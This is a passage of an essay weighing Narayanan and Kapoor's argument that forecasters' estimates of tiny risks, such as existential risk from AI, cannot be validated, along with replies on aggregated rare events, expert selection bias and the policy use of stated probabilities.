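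Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record doesn't show that someone's estimates of very small risks can be trusted, because ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate those risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. Their forecasts differ only on the rarest 1% of events, and on those events their Brier scores differ by less than 0.0001. Luck affects scores far more than that, so it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of identifying the better forecaster.

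That number depends on mixing the rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose two people forecast the same 300 unrelated rare events, one giving each a 1% chance and the other one in a million. If the first forecaster's estimates were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone gave 20% to each of 20 unrelated events, their estimates would imply about a 1% chance that none happened. So we can test whether people exaggerate rare risks in general. It is harder to know whether a good record on earthquakes and coups is evidence of good judgment about AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about this are much better founded.

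They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear existential risks are more likely to take up forecasting. The tournament partly supports this. According to a commenter who quotes its report, about 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Only 9% of the superforecasters had, so this bias is a weaker reason to distrust their lower estimates.

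Even people who like forecasting can share some of these doubts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* was written by someone who usually believes the predictions on forecasting sites but found none of the combined forecasts of existential risk reliable.

Defenders of probability estimates reply that governments can't avoid forecasting. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people making decisions about complex topics rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. A minister who sees no need to restrict AI has also judged the risk, and a stated probability at least lets others challenge that judgement. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus product manager's response to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends using probabilities alongside scenarios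 and qualitative predictions in policy discussions.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because a record of predicting milestones is evidence of skill at predicting more of them. They want governments to choose policies that help even if existential risk from AI is negligible. But they also call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also have to work if the risk is high. They answered the first question by saying that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify their numbers, while people who oppose such limits don't have to. That may be a good rule for a democracy, but it doesn't change how large the risk is.
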